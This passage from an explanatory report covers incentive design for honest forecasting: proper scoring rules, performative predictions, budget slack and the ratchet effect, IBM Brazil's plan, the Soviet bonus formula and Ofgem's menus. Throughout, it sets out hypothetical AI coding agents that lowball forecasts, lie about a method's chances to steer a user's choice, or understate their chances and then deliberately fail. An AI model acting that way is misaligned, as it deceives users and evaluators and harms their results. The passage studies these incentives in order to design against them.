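In this formula, smaller payments reduce the distortion, but that is not true in general. Some risk-averse people become less cautious relative to the sums at stake as those sums grow, and smaller payments distort their reports more. Armantier and Treich had people forecast rolls of two ten-sided dice and scored the forecasts with a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score. Higher payments increased the distortion. With purely hypothetical payments, reports were less biased but noisier. Increasing the accuracy reward to overcome an outside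 stake may therefore make hedging worse.

Risk aversion can also give a forecaster a reason to lowball even when nobody rewards a low forecast. Suppose the forecaster in the formula, with α and *b* both equal to 1, also receives a bonus of 1 if the event happens. A success now earns much more than a failure, and a low forecast narrows the gap by raising the score after a failure. For someone who believes the chance is 80%, the best report falls from 67% to 55%, and for someone who believes it is 50%, the best report falls from 50% to 38%. Armantier and Treich prove that a bonus for the event lowers a risk-averse person's forecast under any proper rule. In their experiment, participants with such a bonus reported significantly lower probabilities.

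An AI agent that earns one reward for solving a task and another for accurately predicting its chances of success is in the same position, but reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so the agent has no reason to hedge. It would have one if developers put the total reward through a function that flattens out at high values.

### Explaining the payments made people less truthful

The *binarized scoring rule* is meant to reward honesty whatever a person's attitude to risk. It converts the quadratic score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report their true belief. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the rule works in practice.

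They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, and asked them to report that probability. Since the students had just seen the right answer, the researchers could recognise a false report without guessing at anyone's beliefs. The prize was $8. If the chance of red was 80%, these were the chances of winning it:

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
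|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, and each made ten such reports. The researchers told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in how much else the students learned about the payments.

| What students learned | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports at other chances |
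|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the procedure | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| The exact figures and a calculator for the overall chance | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| The exact figures | 24.6% | 52.8% |

Seeing the exact figures made students much less truthful, except when the right answer was 50%. Most of the extra false reports were too close to 50%. In another version, students began without the figures but saw after each round the chance of winning their reports had given them. Their overall rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

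Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this, since the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports. The calculator's effect suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances into one. Others may have disliked the low chance of winning if the urn was blue. Reporting 70% instead of 80% raises that chance from 36% to 51% and lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. Because the loss from a small misreport is so slight, a small outside stake can outweigh it, and even without one, people have little reason to take the trouble to be honest. When the researchers dropped the forecasting question and asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of chances, most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

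Danz and colleagues also asked people to forecast their own performance. Participants competed in groups of four at adding two-digit numbers, then gave the probability that they had come first. When participants weren't shown the payment figures, men put this probability 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they were shown the figures, the gap was four points and not statistically significant, because the men's forecasts were closer to the middle. An evaluator who saw only the second set of forecasts would have missed a real difference in confidence.

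As a remedy, Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions with starker rewards, such as whether a probability is above the one cutoff that matters. It is unclear how far their findings apply to AI, because the students read and reasoned about the payments, while training can adjust a model to a scoring rule without the model ever seeing a description of it.

### When users react to the forecast

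The second assumption fails when people act on a forecast in a way that changes the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. For example, a user who hears that a coding agent will probably fail may spend less time helping it, which makes failure more likely.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the chance of success drift towards the forecast. If the agent's chance is *p* when it forecasts honestly, it becomes α*r* + (1 − α)*p* when it forecasts *r*. With α = 0.2, a forecast ten points too low reduces the chance of success by two points. Under the Brier rule, and with α below one half, the best forecast is

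*r* = *p* + α(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative α can represent a user who gives more help after a low forecast. The table applies the formula to a strong and a weak agent.

| User's reaction to a low forecast | Chance of success if honest | Best forecast | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less help (α = 0.2) | 80% | 90% | 82% |
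| Less help (α = 0.2) | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| More help (α = −0.2) | 80% | 76% | 81% |
| More help (α = −0.2) | 20% | 24% | 19% |

In every row, the forecast moves the chance of success away from 50%, because a more predictable outcome gives a better score. In two rows the agent lowballs, though it gets no reward for a low forecast as such. The weak agent discourages its user and fails more often, while the strong agent asks for help and exaggerates how much it needs it.

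Chan also adds an audit that fines the forecaster for any misreport it catches and is more likely to catch larger ones. A larger fine brings the best forecast closer to the truth. But Chan proves that honesty is still not optimal under any strictly proper rule, however large the fine, unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. This is again because a very small lie costs the forecaster almost nothing but already affects the outcome. Paying a flat fee and using only the audit does make honesty optimal, because the forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome. However, the audit has to detect departures from the true probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

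### Forecasts that make themselves true

If a forecast changes the chance of success, an honest forecast must match the chance it produces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point* in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). For the strong agent whose user helps less after a low forecast, the only fixed point is 80%. A forecast of 90%, for example, produces a chance of 82%.

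There can be several honest forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so even an AI restricted to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run less likely.

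Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also bound the gap between that forecast and the probability it produces. For the Brier rule and two outcomes, the gap is at most *L* × |*r* − ½|, where *r* is the forecast and *L* is the most that the probability can change per unit change in the forecast. In the example, *L* is 0.2 and the best forecast is 90%, so the limit is eight percentage points, which equals the actual gap between 90% and 82%. The distortion is therefore small when the user reacts only slightly to the forecast.

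With two outcomes, such as success and failure, other proper rules can make the gap as small as a designer wants. Oesterheld and colleagues base these rules on an exponential curve. In the example, the curve *e*^(20*r*) would keep the gap within one percentage point, but it would also penalize a small error near 80% about 160,000 times as heavily as the same error near 20%. An agent trained with it would therefore have little reason to learn accurate forecasts for hard tasks. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule that keeps the gap this small has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, such as success, partial success and failure, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

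A different training method can avoid the problem. Developers could repeatedly record how often the agent succeeds after giving its current forecast, then train it to forecast that frequency next time. If the strong agent first forecast 50%, it would succeed 74% of the time. After forecasting 74%, it would succeed 78.8% of the time, and over further rounds its forecasts would approach 80%. Each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so the agent gets no credit for influencing them. Reinforcement learning that included the user's reaction would instead favour a forecast of 90%, which has a better average score.

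### Asking what would happen under each choice

Sometimes no forecast can come true. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise, while a reassuring forecast leads them to do nothing and cases climb. They propose forecasting cases both with and without distancing. A coding agent would likewise report its chance of success with the user's help and its chance without it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the user's choice of whether to help, and nothing else influences both that choice and the outcome, each chance has a single correct value that the forecast can't change.

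The agent may still gain by lying, because its answers influence what the user chooses. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to a coding agent. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug by rewriting a module and a 25% chance by patching it, and the user chooses the method with the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, the user chooses the rewrite, and the agent's average Brier loss is 0.25. If the agent puts the rewrite at 20%, the user chooses the patch, where the agent's honest forecast of 25% has a lower average loss of 0.19. The lie halves the user's chance of success, and it goes undiscovered because the user never tries the rewrite.

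Boeken and colleagues prove that if the user might react in any way, no ordinary scoring rule with varying scores can guarantee correct forecasts, even of the method she chooses. They offer two ways around this. If she always picks the method that looks best for her given the forecasts, the developer can reward the agent with whatever the user gains. An agent that earns 1 for a fixed bug then has a higher expected reward if she chooses the rewrite. The developer can add a proper score to make the forecast accurate, as long as that score can never outweigh the difference between the two methods, which is 0.25 here. To do this, the developer must know what the user values and the smallest difference she might face.

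The other solution removes the reward for predictability. The average Brier loss is the squared forecast error plus *p*(1 − *p*), and only the second part gives the agent a reason to steer the user towards predictable outcomes. Boeken and colleagues estimate the first part alone from repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *s* of *n* attempts after forecasting *r*, the estimate is

(*s* − *r*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

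This estimate is correct on average with as few as two attempts, although a single estimate can be far off or even negative. It suits software agents better than people because an evaluator can run many copies of an agent on the same task. But the attempts must be independent, and users must react to the same forecast in each. When the agent gives separate forecasts for several methods, the evaluator can use the estimate to check only the forecasts for methods that users choose.

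### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the user towards a predictable method, because doing so improves every forecaster's accuracy equally.

Suppose two copies of the coding agent forecast both methods, and the user takes the higher forecast for each method. If both copies are honest, she chooses the rewrite and both score zero on average. If one copy gives the rewrite a 20% chance, she still chooses it because the other copy gives it 50%, and the first copy's average score falls to −0.09. If one copy overstated the patch's chances at 60%, she would choose the patch, but that copy would score −0.12.

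In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, the user chooses the method she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and every forecast for that method is honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for the other methods may still be wrong. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a rival knows less about the coding agent than the agent does.

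Hudson also trained small neural networks to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, in a simulation where their forecasts influenced which action a user took. With ordinary scoring, the networks' accuracy across all the actions rose and then fell sharply, while the user's results stopped improving, but with zero-sum scoring both kept improving. This held even when the two competing forecasts came from the same network, with different parts randomly switched off to make them disagree. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned.

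But competition doesn't remove the effect of an outside stake. An agent can't control its rival's accuracy, so if it loses 0.2 times its forecast, its best forecast for a task with an 80% chance of success is still 70%. If its rival has the same stake and also forecasts 70%, their accuracy scores cancel out and neither is penalized for the lie.

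## Why do people and firms under-promise?

Companies have long paid many managers bonuses for reaching targets they helped set, which rewards them for forecasting low. Company records show how much this incentive lowers forecasts and what besides money affects them.

### Budgetary slack and the ratchet effect

*Budgetary slack* is the gap between what a manager expects to achieve and the easier target the manager proposes. The *ratchet effect* is the incentive to hold back now because good results raise future targets.

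Suppose a sales manager sells machines in a region that head office knows little about. Each year the market is equally likely to be weak, normal or strong, and the manager can sell 85, 100 or 115 machines accordingly. An honest forecast is 100. Head office sets the target halfway between the manager's forecast and last year's sales, which were also 100. It pays a $9,000 bonus for reaching the target and nothing extra for exceeding it, and it rejects any forecast below 70 as implausible.

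If the manager forecasts 100 machines in the first year, the target is 100, and the manager loses the bonus if the market is weak. A forecast of 70 lowers the target to 85, which the manager can reach in any market. The lower forecast contains 30 machines of slack, and head office's formula removes only half of it.

Now suppose the first year's market is strong. Once the manager reaches the target, each further sale earns nothing and raises next year's target by half a machine. The table shows the manager's options.

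| Forecast each year | Machines sold in year 1 | Target in year 2 | Chance of reaching it | Average bonus, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 | 107.5 | 1 in 3 | $12,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 in 3 | $15,000 |
| 70 | 115 | 92.5 | 2 in 3 | $15,000 |
| 70 | 100 | 85 | certain | $18,000 |

The manager who forecasts honestly and serves every customer earns the least. Forecasting low adds $3,000 on average, turning away 15 customers adds the same, and doing both adds $6,000. A manager who can delay those 15 orders until January doesn't need to forecast low. With a forecast of 100 and 15 sales carried over, the manager is certain to reach the second year's target of 100.

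*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes the same problem in terms of effort. Raising sales by 10% may take extra work every year, but if each result becomes the next year's starting point, the manager is paid for the improvement only once. Jensen also cites Donald Roy, who worked for almost a year in a machine shop that paid lathe operators by the piece up to a limit. Roy secretly recorded his own and his colleagues' output, and estimated that productivity would have been 33% to 150% higher if the pay system had not led workers to hold back. Roy's estimate covers only one shop, and a limit on pay discourages extra work even if targets never rise.

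### Before and after a bonus

The clearest field evidence comes from companies that changed how they paid employees. Martinez (2002) describes the design of a 1999 study by Walker and Johnson, who followed a large American consumer-products company as it began to tie its sales employees' pay to their budgets. They collected ten years of quarterly sales and two estimates of each quarter's sales to test whether employees' own estimates became easier to reach after the change. The actual sales matter because a lower estimate might just reflect a weaker market.

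*An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal* (2010) made a similar comparison for 61 stores of a US retailer over ten quarters. After the retailer introduced a bonus for performance against goals that store managers helped to set, the goals fell and predicted sales more accurately. Accuracy improved partly because the goals took more account of the previous period's sales, and partly because managers were "meeting but not beating" their goals. Anyone who checked only whether goals matched results would have mistaken the managers' behavior for better forecasting. An evaluator could similarly mistake an agent that understates its chances and then deliberately fails for a well-calibrated one.

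Some of the retailer's managers obtained lower goals than others, regardless of who supervised them. After the bonus began, managers further from retirement were more likely to obtain lower goals. This fits the ratchet effect, because they had more years to benefit from a low starting goal.

Supervisors may also want low targets for their subordinates. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those workers' quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

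### A company where high forecasts paid

People overstate their forecasts when doing so helps them. In *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, Scheele (2017) studied a large European drug company under the name PharmaCo. Its product managers forecast demand three months ahead, and the factories used the forecasts to plan production. The product managers earned bonuses for revenue and market share, so they wanted plenty of stock to sell. The demand managers were responsible for keeping stock levels down, and one complained that product managers "always plan with buffers in their forecasts".

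In January 2010 PharmaCo began a trial in one country that tied 6% of each product manager's variable pay to forecast accuracy. Variable pay was about 12% of salary, so only about 0.7% of salary depended on accuracy. The table compares the year before PharmaCo announced the trial with the first year of the new bonus. The accuracy figure is 100% minus the average percentage error, with errors above 100% counted as 100%. If forecasts had no bias, about half would be too high.

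| Products | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription medicines | Forecasts that were too high | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| Prescription medicines | Accuracy | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Consumer products | Forecasts that were too high | 68.6% | 55.4% |
| Consumer products | Accuracy | 55.2% | 62.6% |

Such a small bonus probably didn't work through money alone. The share of high forecasts had already fallen during the six months of planning, before anyone's pay depended on accuracy, although Scheele warns that seasonal effects may have distorted the figures for those months. One team leader thought the most important step was making accuracy one of the product managers' objectives, because this "showed that it matters". The trial covered one country and had no comparison group, and a government price cut disrupted orders for prescription medicines in the second year.

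### Companies that forecast their own earnings

Investors compare a listed company's profits with what its managers and outside analysts predicted. Managers can therefore benefit from hinting that earnings will be weak, so that analysts lower their forecasts and the company then beats them. Chief executives can also have a personal stake, since those in America tend to get smaller bonuses when quarterly earnings fall short of analysts' forecasts.

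Japan is a useful place to study companies' own forecasts because the Tokyo Stock Exchange in effect requires almost every listed company to publish one for the coming year, while companies in the United States choose whether to do so. Otomasa, Shiiba and Shuto (2015) found in *Management Earnings Forecasts as a Performance Target in Executive Compensation Contracts* that Japanese executives' cash pay depends on how far earnings exceed the company's initial forecast. This resembles the outcome-minus-forecast rule.

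Yet most Japanese companies start the year with forecasts that are too high, then lower them before reporting their results. A low initial forecast would help the executives' pay but might alarm investors. Lowering the forecast later doesn't make the initial one easier to beat, but it avoids a bad surprise when the results come out. The executives face the same opposing pressures as a coding agent that competes for tasks.

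Slack in a company's internal budgets can make its public forecasts more pessimistic. Yasukata (2016), in *Management Forecasts Ratcheting and its Effect on Management Forecast Errors*, reports that surveys found a close link between Japanese companies' earnings forecasts and their internal budgets. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study that combined a postal survey of listed Japanese firms with records of their forecasts and results. The survey measured how much lower-level managers took part in setting budgets, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each extra point, the chance of a pessimistic earnings forecast was about 2.7 to 3.2 percentage points higher. If every point has the same effect, a pessimistic forecast is 16 to 19 percentage points more likely at the most participative firms than at the least participative.

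Firms that involve their managers more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that participation causes pessimism. But the link was stronger where lower-level managers' pay depended closely on performance, as one would expect if they were padding their budgets. Even an honest executive who adds up padded budgets will publish a forecast that is too low, and a lead AI agent that adds up its subagents' forecasts could make the same mistake.

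Companies can also make a forecast come true. Some managers admit to delaying worthwhile projects or cutting research, advertising or maintenance to reach an earnings target. Japanese firms have sold securities and fixed assets to avoid revising their forecasts.

### Does paying for targets pay people to lie?

Jensen argues that target-based bonuses reward managers for lying both when they set targets and when they report results. Superiors who expect low forecasts exaggerate what their subordinates can do, so nobody has a reason to give an honest estimate. In one of his examples, a sales vice president at a beverage company greatly understated demand for the coming quarter so that he could easily exceed the figure. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product during an important holiday season.

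He also describes an equipment maker that shipped unfinished machines from England to a warehouse in the Netherlands and completed them there, at great cost, so it could record the sales in time for its managers to earn their bonuses.

Jensen also claims that managers who have learned to lie about budgets go on to mislead colleagues, the board, customers and investors, and that almost none of them think of it as lying. He supports this mainly with cases of accounting fraud. At the Korean unit of the software company Lernout & Hauspie, for example, managers chasing sales bonuses invented 70% of the nearly $160 million in sales they reported. Such cases show that people will commit fraud to reach a target, but not that padding budgets made them more willing to do so.

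Targets also have benefits. A factory needs a forecast to decide how much to make, and Jensen would keep budgets for planning but not use them to decide pay or promotions. Targets can also motivate people. Jensen quotes a review in which the psychologist Edwin Locke counts more than 500 studies of goal-setting at work, about 90% of them with positive results. According to one survey in that review, goals improved performance in real organisations by 16% on average.

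A superior may do better to tolerate some budget slack than to eliminate it. Superiors can often see that a budget is padded but can't see how hard a subordinate works, and an experiment by Schatzberg and Stevens (2008) suggests that padding and shirking can interact in ways that improve an organisation's performance.

Jensen accepts that targets are worthwhile if the improvement in performance outweighs the harm from gaming. He guesses that the harm is usually greater, but says there is no good statistical evidence either way. Locke's figures can't settle this, because a short experiment can measure extra effort but not the damage from a misleading plan months later.

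### Under-promise and over-deliver?

People can have a reason to promise little even when no bonus depends on it, because a lower promise is easier to keep. According to Time, Gneezy's research with Epley shows that someone who breaks a promise is likely to seem more selfish, less generous and less fair.

Exceeding a promise, however, seems to earn little extra credit. Chicago Booth's *Don't bother doing more than you promised* reports that students in the puzzle experiment described earlier thought helpers who solved fifteen puzzles had worked no harder than those who solved the promised ten. They did think helpers who solved only five had made less effort.

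Government Executive (2014) describes the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, people imagined a friend who had promised to comment on a paper and then did less than promised, exactly as promised, or exceptionally well. In the other, people recalled promises from their own lives. According to PsyPost's *Just keep your promises*, Gneezy became interested in the subject after noticing that she felt no appreciation when Amazon parcels arrived earlier than promised.

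Exceeding a promise may count for slightly more in hindsight. In Chicago Booth Review's chart of happiness ratings, people looking back rated a broken promise at −2, a kept one at 3 and an exceeded one at about 3.5. Keeping a promise instead of breaking it therefore raised the rating about ten times as much as exceeding it did. A final experiment, described in the paper's abstract in CME Outfitters' *Keep your promises but don't exceed them*, suggests that people overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue exceeded ones.

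These findings support half of the advice to under-promise and over-deliver. It makes sense to promise only what one can reliably do, but doing much more than promised gains little. The puzzle experiment varied the work and kept the promise fixed, so it doesn't show whether the same work would have been better received after a lower promise. A direct test would compare a helper who promised five puzzles and solved ten with one who promised ten and solved ten.

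### Pay rules and human nature

Even without the bonus, people would still have some reason to game a target. Jensen cites an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues in which participants could lie about their performance. Among those who came close to a goal, 48% lied when there was a reward for reaching it and 34.8% when there was none. Among people with similar results who had only been told to do their best, 14.8% lied. Setting a goal therefore raised the share who lied by 20 percentage points, and rewarding people for reaching it raised the share by another 13.

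Several human traits could explain why people care about meeting a goal even when no money depends on it. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A loss-averse manager who scores 95 is more upset by missing a target of 100 than pleased by beating a target of 90. Another is fear of blame. Some of PharmaCo's demand managers believed they could forecast better than the product managers, but one said they would be blamed for every shortage if they took over the job. People also care how they look to others. PharmaCo's head of product management thought the new accuracy target worked because managers had to discuss their results with their boss, and nobody likes to present a missed objective.

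Other traits make people's forecasts more honest than their pay alone would. According to Scheele, if PharmaCo's product managers had cared only about their pay, their forecasts should in theory have contained no information about demand. In fact the forecasts were too high but still rose and fell with demand, which Scheele attributes partly to the managers' wish to be trustworthy. An AI agent may not have that wish.

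The incentives in the sales manager's example, by contrast, come entirely from the bonus formula and the odds. They would apply equally to an AI agent whose reward depended on a target set from its own forecast and its last result, even if the agent did not fear blame or care about its image. A language model may, however, have learned to write as if it did. Human traits can still affect the agent's forecasts through the people who judge it, such as users who punish a broken promise more than they reward extra work.

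## Which pay schemes make people forecast honestly?

A bonus for reaching a self-set target gives a manager a reason to forecast low. One remedy is to pay a larger bonus for reaching a higher target. Soviet planners, IBM's business in Brazil and Britain's energy regulator have tried versions of this.

### The Soviet bonus formula

In 1971 the Soviet Union began introducing a bonus system that was mandatory for every state enterprise. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out how managers would respond. Planners first gave an enterprise a provisional target and a provisional bonus for meeting it. The manager could then choose a different target. The bonus rose by β for each unit the manager added to the target and fell by β for each unit removed. At the end of the year, the enterprise earned a further α for each unit it produced above its chosen target, or lost γ for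 each unit it was short.

The formula rewards accuracy only if α < β < γ. The Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 5, the bonus starts from zero, and a manager knows that the factory will make exactly 100 units. A target of 100 earns 200. A target of 90 earns 180 plus 10 for the surplus, a total of 190. A target of 110 earns 220 minus 50 for the shortfall, a total of 170. The exact forecast earns the most, because each unit the target falls below 100 lowers the bonus by 1 and each unit it goes above 100 lowers the bonus by 3.

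The enterprise also always gains by producing more, which isn't true under a fixed bonus. Below the target, an extra unit saves the enterprise 5, and above the target it earns 1.

### What the formula elicits when the result is uncertain

Managers rarely know their results in advance. Suppose that a coding agent has to say how many of 100 tasks it will solve, and consider whether it should raise its target by one. If it goes on to reach the higher target, the extra unit earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If it falls short, the extra unit earns β but costs γ, a loss of γ − β. Let *s* be the chance of falling short. The agent should keep raising its target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

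(1 − *s*)(β − α) = *s*(γ − β), which gives *s* = (β − α)/(γ − α).

The best target is thus a quantile, a number that the result has a fixed chance of falling below. The three rates determine that chance, and the agent's own prospects then determine the number. The table applies the formula to an agent that solves each of the 100 tasks independently with probability 0.8.

| α | β | γ | Chance of falling short, by the formula | Best target |
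|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 75% | 83 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 50% | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 25% | 77 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 5% | 73 |
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 1% | 70 |

The agent can't match these chances exactly because it solves a whole number of tasks. It has a 19% chance of solving fewer than 77 and a 26% chance of solving fewer than 78, and 77 is the better choice.

When the penalty for a shortfall is harsh, an agent does best by reporting a low figure. With γ at 101, it does best by promising 70 tasks, even though it expects to solve 80. Someone who loses trust in an agent after one broken promise but hardly notices extra work is in effect applying rates like those in the last row.

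A target of 77 is an honest answer to how many tasks the agent can solve with roughly three-in-four confidence, and it need not mislead anyone who knows the rates. But a user could mistake it for the agent's average, and an evaluator who doesn't allow for the rates could mistake it for lowballing, since the agent will reach or beat 77 in about 81% of batches. A developer can get a figure in the middle of the range by putting β halfway between α and γ, as the Soviet rule does if α and γ are each exactly 30% away from β.

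Setting a target below the best one lowers the agent's average bonus only slightly. With rates of 1, 2 and 5, a target of 77 earns an average bonus of about 155 and a target of 70 earns about 150. If the agent had an outside reason to aim low that was worth more than 5, 70 would be the better choice.

Weitzman argued that the rates should reflect what forecasts are worth to the people who rely on them. β should match the value of a unit promised in advance, α the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ the loss from a one-unit shortfall. For raw materials that many other factories need, γ should be high, and planners should then want a cautious target. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

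He also extended the formula to managers who can make up for a bad year with extra effort. Suppose the coding agent can turn a failed task into a success by using computing time that costs it 3, less than the penalty of 5. It will then make up any shortfall, so missing the target in effect costs it 3. With α at 1 and β at 2, its best target rises from 77 to 80, and the agent always reaches it. Risk aversion, by contrast, makes managers choose more cautious targets.

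The formula covers a single period, so it doesn't remove the ratchet effect. Suppose planners reset the provisional target to last year's output and leave the provisional bonus unchanged. With rates of 1, 2 and 5, each unit above the chosen target earns the manager 1 this year and costs 2 next year, so the manager does better by holding it back. Soviet planners meant to limit this problem by fixing the rates and provisional targets for five years at a time, but Weitzman could not tell whether they did. In the past, the authorities had sometimes adjusted bonus schemes to even out payments between enterprises. Weitzman later modelled the problem over many periods in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

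In 1976 there was little evidence on how the reform worked. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened. Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but withheld judgement until he could see it in practice.

### Gonik's plan at IBM Brazil

In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a plan that IBM's Brazilian operation had used to stop salespeople from forecasting low to get easier quotas. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) explains that each salesperson forecast the sales in their territory, and their pay depended on both the forecast and the actual sales. For a given forecast, pay rose with sales along a line with bends in it, as in the Soviet formula. The plan was meant to reward both accurate forecasting and hard work.

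Gonik reported that the plan worked well, but Gonik had also proposed and implemented it. The report doesn't show how the same salespeople would have forecast under another scheme.

Chen compared the plan with a *menu of linear contracts*, in which the salesperson chooses between combinations of fixed pay and commission. Suppose one contract pays $60 plus $0.40 per unit sold, and another pays $20 plus $0.80 per unit. They pay the same at 100 units. A salesperson who expects to sell 120 will prefer the second contract, and one who expects to sell 80 will prefer the first, so the firm learns something about the market from the choice without asking for a forecast.

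In Chen's model, sales depend on the salesperson's effort, on luck and on whether the market is good or bad, which only the salesperson knows. The firm must decide how much to produce before it sees sales. Chen calculated the best version of the menu and of Gonik's plan for a range of cases, and the menu gave the firm a higher expected profit, apparently because Gonik's plan could not induce different levels of effort in good and bad markets. A scheme can therefore elicit an accurate forecast but motivate work poorly.

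### Ofgem's menus for network companies

The British energy regulator Ofgem ran a much larger trial of menus. It sets spending allowances for the private monopolies that run Britain's gas and electricity networks, and each company keeps a share of whatever it doesn't spend. A generous allowance is easier to beat, so a company gains by overstating its costs, just as a sales manager gains by understating sales.

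From 2005 Ofgem used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. A company that forecast costs close to Ofgem's estimate kept a larger share of any saving, bore a larger share of any overspend and received a larger upfront payment. The following figures come from a menu in Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), where "totex" means total expenditure. They show a company's gain or loss in millions of pounds when Ofgem's estimate is £100m.

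| Actual spending | Forecast £100m | Forecast £110m | Forecast £120m | Forecast £130m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| £110m | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| £120m | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |

In every row, the company does best if its forecast equals its actual spending. But the reward for accuracy is small. A company that spends £100m loses only about £0.12m by forecasting £110m. As with the Brier score, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so moderate exaggeration costs the company little.

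The menu also works only if a company can't influence Ofgem's estimate. Suppose a company forecasts £110m and this persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100m to £101m. If the menu scales with the estimate and the company spends £100m, it ends up with about £2.9m, compared with £2.5m for an honest forecast. Raising the estimate by 0.25% would be enough to offset the penalty for the inflated forecast.

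In the Ofgem price controls that began in 2013, companies systematically forecast that they would spend more than they did. Ofgem compared their forecasts with the costs they expected by the end of the period and found gaps of up to 23%. It accepted that part of the difference could be genuine savings, since companies had an incentive to find them.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2018) proposed dropping the menu. Its main argument was that Ofgem's estimates drew partly on the companies' own information, so a company might expect a high forecast to raise its allowance by more than the penalty. Ofgem also thought that companies might accept a lower expected profit for less risk of overspending. The menu was also complicated, and Ofgem saw no evidence that companies paid their own staff for accurate and ambitious forecasts, so an incentive for the company might not reach the people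 who prepare its figures.

Ofgem had considered stronger penalties for inaccurate forecasts. In one of its examples, a company forecasts that it will spend £105m but spends £85m. Under the existing menu for gas distribution, it earns £0.3m less than if it had forecast accurately, and under the stronger menu it earns £2m less. But even under the stronger versions Ofgem tested, a company that overstated its costs by 15% would lose the equivalent of only about 1% of its spending. Stronger penalties also would not have made Ofgem's estimates independent.

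When Ofgem consulted companies about the menu, some thought it would have influenced them more if Ofgem had shared the design earlier, and one said it had produced better results than no incentive at all. The high forecasts don't refute that company's claim, because nobody knows what the same companies would have forecast without the menu.

Ofgem confirmed the change in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019). A company's share of savings and overspends now depends on how much of its allowance Ofgem can estimate independently, for example from past spending, competitive tenders or outside benchmarks. Ofgem's working assumption was a share of 50% for costs it can estimate independently and 15% for the rest. A company with £60m of the first kind and £40m of the second would keep 36% of any saving. If an allowance is too high because Ofgem had to rely on the company's own estimates,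 the company now profits less from the error.

The new rules also penalise companies for poor forecasts. If Ofgem removes a poorly justified cost from a plan, the company pays a penalty of 10% of that cost. A company can also earn a reward for forecasting below Ofgem's benchmark. The reward is the difference multiplied by the company's share of savings. If that share is 36%, a forecast £5m below the benchmark earns £1.8m upfront. The company would earn the same amount later if it spent £5m less than the benchmark without revealing the saving in its forecast, so it has a small reason to reveal the saving early. Ofgem pays the reward only if the information helps it to set allowances.

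One company objected that the lower share weakens the incentive to save where costs are uncertain and good management could help most. Ofgem accepted those weaker incentives so that it would pay less for inflated forecasts.

### Laboratory experiments on budgets

Company records seldom show what managers privately expected. In an experiment, researchers can measure or control it, and can assign pay schemes at random.

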